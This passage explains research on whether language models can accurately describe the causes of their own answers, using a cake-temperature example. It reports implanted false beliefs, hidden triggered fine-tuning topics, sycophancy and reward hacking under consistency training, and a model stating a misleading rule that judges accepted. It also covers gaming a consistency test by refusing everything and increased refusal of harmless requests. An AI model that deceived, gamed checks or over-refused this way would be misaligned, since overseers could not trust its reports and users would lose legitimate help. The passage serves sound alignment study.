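Most users cannot check a model's training records. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning datasets are often private or too large to work with directly.

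### Changing the alleged cause

A document can be in the training data without having affected the answer. To find out whether an alleged cause mattered, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

An explanation is easy to test when the alleged cause is in the conversation or could be added to it. Suppose a model gives 450°F in a cake recipe, then writes that it was thinking of a convection oven. The user can open a new conversation, mention that the oven has no fan, and ask for the recipe again. If the model still writes 450°F, its explanation is probably wrong. If it writes 350°F, the explanation gains some support, although mentioning an ordinary oven may have prompted the usual temperature whatever caused the original answer.

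When the alleged cause is in the training data, the developers have to repeat the training to test it. They could make one version of the cake model without the imitation textbooks and another without any of the 40,000 artificial documents. If the first still recommended 450°F and the second did not, the artificial documents would be the cause, but it would be hard to say how much the textbooks contributed. Slocum and colleagues could usually implant a belief with far fewer than 40,000 documents, so the remaining documents could have implanted this one without the textbooks.

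### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a model says, "I use 450°F when I write recipes and 350°F when I answer general questions." If that is true, it will write 450°F in a new muffin recipe and 350°F in a baking quiz. Researchers can give the explanation to a second model, ask it to predict the first model's answers to new requests, and count how many it gets right.

The score has to allow for what the second model could have predicted without help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does this with a measure called normalised simulatability gain:

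gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 85% of the time with it, the gain is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, which means the explanation provided half of the possible improvement. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made the second model less accurate.

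This test works better for claims about behaviour than for claims about where a belief came from. "I learned it from a textbook" and "I learned it from a website" imply almost the same answers to new baking questions, so a prediction test could hardly distinguish between them.

### Training statements to match behaviour

Developers can also use the prediction test as a reward in training. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) calls a model self-consistent if what it says about its behaviour in one context predicts what it does in another. The model produces the description and the behaviour separately, without seeing one when it produces the other.

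Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model how it handles a certain kind of request, and separately give it a request of that kind.
2. They sample several descriptions and several responses.
3. They score each description by how well it fits the model's most probable response, and each response by how well it fits the model's most probable description.
4. They adjust the weights to make the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

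The researchers decide which side should change. Explanation training changes the descriptions, behaviour training changes the responses, and mixed training changes both. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

They first tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. They fine-tuned the model to produce strings of simulated flips for every coin, but told it the actual probability for only 50 of them. For another 40, they used explanation training and scored each stated probability, p, against the model's own flips:

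score = (h ln p + t ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

Here h is the number of heads and t the number of tails. If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore scores best when it describes its own flips accurately, and the researchers don't need to supply the true probability.

The researchers measured the result with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average for every coin. For the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For the last ten coins, which they had left out of the consistency training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. Ten coins is a small test, but the model seems to have learned to describe its behaviour beyond the cases it practised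 on.

The second experiment was about refusing requests. The model described in two or three sentences how it handled a category of requests, such as those involving personal information, and separately responded to requests in that category. Because no formula can decide whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, the researchers used eight copies of the same model as judges, prompted each with a different moral outlook, and averaged their scores.

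Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested the rules. It predicted, with and without the rule, whether the trained model would refuse 400 borderline requests. It also used each rule to write new requests that the trained model should refuse. A separate benchmark, HarmBench, measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Training | Gain in predicting refusals | Refused when the rule said it would | Harmful requests that succeeded |
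|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% |
| Mixed | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Before training, the model's rules made Gemini's predictions of the model's behaviour slightly worse. After explanation training, the rules raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to about 95% (a calculated figure). Behaviour training made the model safer, but its rules no longer helped Gemini predict its behaviour. One reason is that the model had moved towards the cautious behaviour Gemini would have predicted without the rules. After behaviour training, the model also refused about 10% of harmless requests, up from 3% or less.

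The method needs examples on both sides of a rule. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which rarely refused anything, a vague rule scored as well as a precise one and the gains in predictability were small.

### The argument for self-consistency

Developers normally reward a model for one answer at a time. The reward for a cake recipe, for example, does not depend on what the model later says about oven temperatures. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is why many faults persist. A model that agrees with whatever each user believes may look reasonable in every conversation, and the problem becomes clear only when someone compares the conversations.

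The researchers propose training models on the relations between answers, including the relation between what a model says about itself and what it does. Checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the ideal answer, and models can do much of the checking. The researchers also expect deception to be harder to sustain if a model's explanations have to match its actions across many different situations.

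The position paper does not call for perfect consistency, and it acknowledges several risks. A model could pass a consistency test by saying that it refuses everything and then refusing everything. Strong pressure towards consistency might also give a model a more stable picture of itself, which could help it anticipate oversight. The researchers accept that agreement between explanations and behaviour does not guarantee honesty. Several of them also worked on Self-CTRL, so that experiment does not independently support their argument.

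### How a consistent account can be wrong

An example from Self-CTRL shows how little a perfect score can mean. A user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a software company's product priorities. The original model wrote the policy, and none of the eight judges thought this followed the model's stated rule. After behaviour training, the model refused, and all eight thought it followed the rule.

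After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, and all eight judges were satisfied again. Its rule for requests about AI and human control now excluded only unrelated material, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems. The judges accepted this rule even though their instructions were to reject any rule that was not relevant to the request. The underlying problem, which Pres and colleagues describe as their biggest limitation, is that the judges check whether a response complies with a rule, not whether the rule would have predicted the response.

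Behaviour training can even make a model start to behave as its false explanation describes. Suppose the cake model's explanation is "I use 450°F for convection ovens and 350°F for other ovens", but it has been writing 450°F in recipes for every kind of oven. If a developer rewards it for acting on this statement, it will gradually learn to do so. The statement will then be accurate and pass a prediction test, but it will still be false as an explanation of the original recipe. A developer who tests only the new model might take its behaviour as evidence that this explanation was true.

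Explanation training avoids that problem because it aims to leave the behaviour unchanged, but it cannot show where the behaviour came from. Two models that behave alike would get the same score for the same statement, even if they had learned 450°F from different sources.

Training a model to agree with itself can also strengthen a false belief. Suppose developers ask the cake model for a temperature three times and train it on the majority answer. If it answers 450°F 60% of the time, that figure wins the vote with probability

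0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If the model learns to give 450°F at this new rate, that answer will win about 72% of votes in the next round. The model gradually stops contradicting itself but settles on the wrong temperature.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested a related danger. The researchers fine-tuned open models to misbehave in various ways, then applied seven methods that reward agreement between a model's outputs. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But they tended to increase sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

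Some of these methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if answers with higher scores are more likely to contain it. In their experiments, selection contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Fine-tuning the models on their own outputs without selection produced much of the reduction in other faults. None of the seven methods compares a model's explanation with its behaviour, so the results do not show that Self-CTRL has the same effects.

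### Training a model to report causes

Another approach is to find out by experiment what caused a model's answer, then train the model to report it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained the model to predict whether it would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

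After training, 83.4% of Qwen's predictions were completely correct, up from 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change in its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1% of the time.

The method also worked for causes inside the model. The researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations for "Rome is the capital of" and asked Qwen to predict its new answer. Qwen was right 5.0% of the time before training and 64.0% after. Llama, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was right 54.1% of the time.

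Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage as evidence of privileged access, but a third experiment suggests that similarity between models may be enough to explain it. When they trained models to describe what certain patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations respond to, the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.2. In all three experiments, the trained model was explaining a fixed copy from before the training, so it was not strictly describing its current self.

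The hints and activations are causes that a researcher can change while the model is running, unlike the 40,000 baking documents. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use similar training to make a model summarise the examples that influenced it most, but they did not test this.

Goel and colleagues studied a question closer to the cake user's by training models to describe what a fine-tuning run had changed. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic. They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any copy to make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

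Each copy normally hid its topic, so that one, for example, talked about basketball only when a message began with a particular code. The researchers tested the adapter on 100 copies with topics that were not in its training data, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3 4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. In a second test, they fine-tuned each copy on 100 invented news stories about a single event and trained an adapter to recover the headline. The average score was 4.22 with the adapter and 1.00 without it.

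These answers depend on what fine-tuning did to the weights, so they are better evidence about the past than a plausible story. With a suitable adapter, the cake model might report that its fine-tuning was about baking temperatures. But each adapter worked for only one kind of question. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies, both little better than with no adapter.

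The researchers also trained adapters to name the secret code that triggered the hidden topic. The adapters failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than a behaviour because a model might recognise the trigger without storing it in readable form, as a program can with a password.

Even a successful adapter would answer only part of the cake user's question. If the model reported "My fine-tuning was about baking temperatures", the user still would not know whether researchers were planting a falsehood or a developer was trying to update the model. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues had a similar limitation, since they never got the Llama model to report why its behaviours had been implanted.

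Li and colleagues warn developers not to rely too heavily on trained self-descriptions, and say that high-stakes uses will always need checks by more rigorous methods. They add that a misaligned model that better understands its own workings might be better at deception.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

People who cannot check an explanation tend to reward a plausible reason over "I don't know why". Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting facts in the model, because they then know where each fact came from and can mark the model's explanations right or wrong.

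Suppose a correct explanation earns 1 point, "I don't know why" earns 0 and a wrong explanation loses 3. If the model's best explanation has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75, so below that level the model scores better by admitting ignorance. Without the penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right would score better than admitting ignorance. The developers would also have to include many ordinary facts in the training, because otherwise the model could score well by always saying that researchers had implanted the belief.

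A related method rewards models for stating their confidence accurately. According to the position paper, Damani and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to produce models whose stated confidence reflects how often they are right. The method also requires an answer key from outside the model.

In 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried another way of encouraging admissions. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, they asked it for a "confession", a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and did not let it affect the reward for the original answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. The model often admitted to faults it had concealed in its answer, and the training made it modestly better at doing so.

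A confession describes what the model has just done, so a judge can often check it against the transcript. The cake model could confess to giving two incompatible temperatures, but it would need some information about the false documents to confess that it learned one of the temperatures from them. A judge without the training records could not tell whether that second confession was true.

### Telling a model about its training

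Developers could tell the model what they did. A note in the cake model's context might read, "We fine-tuned you on 40,000 artificial documents that give a false baking temperature of 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F." The model could then explain its contradiction correctly. Developers could also train it on the same information, much as Anthropic trained Claude on a document about its values.

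The note would have to be specific, since the general warning that Slocum and colleagues gave their models did little to weaken the false beliefs. It would also have to be accurate, because the model has no memory of the training to check it against.

Developers can disclose only what they know. The team behind talkie, for example, could not have told their model which document it had learned about Roosevelt from. Even a complete account of the training data could not explain why the cake model used 450°F in the recipe and 350°F a few messages later, though it could explain why the model knows both temperatures.

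Sometimes telling a model what its training changed would defeat the purpose of that training. When researchers replace a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, they need the model to keep treating those falsehoods as true. If they told it what they had replaced, it could identify which of its answers were false, and so could anyone who got it to repeat that information.
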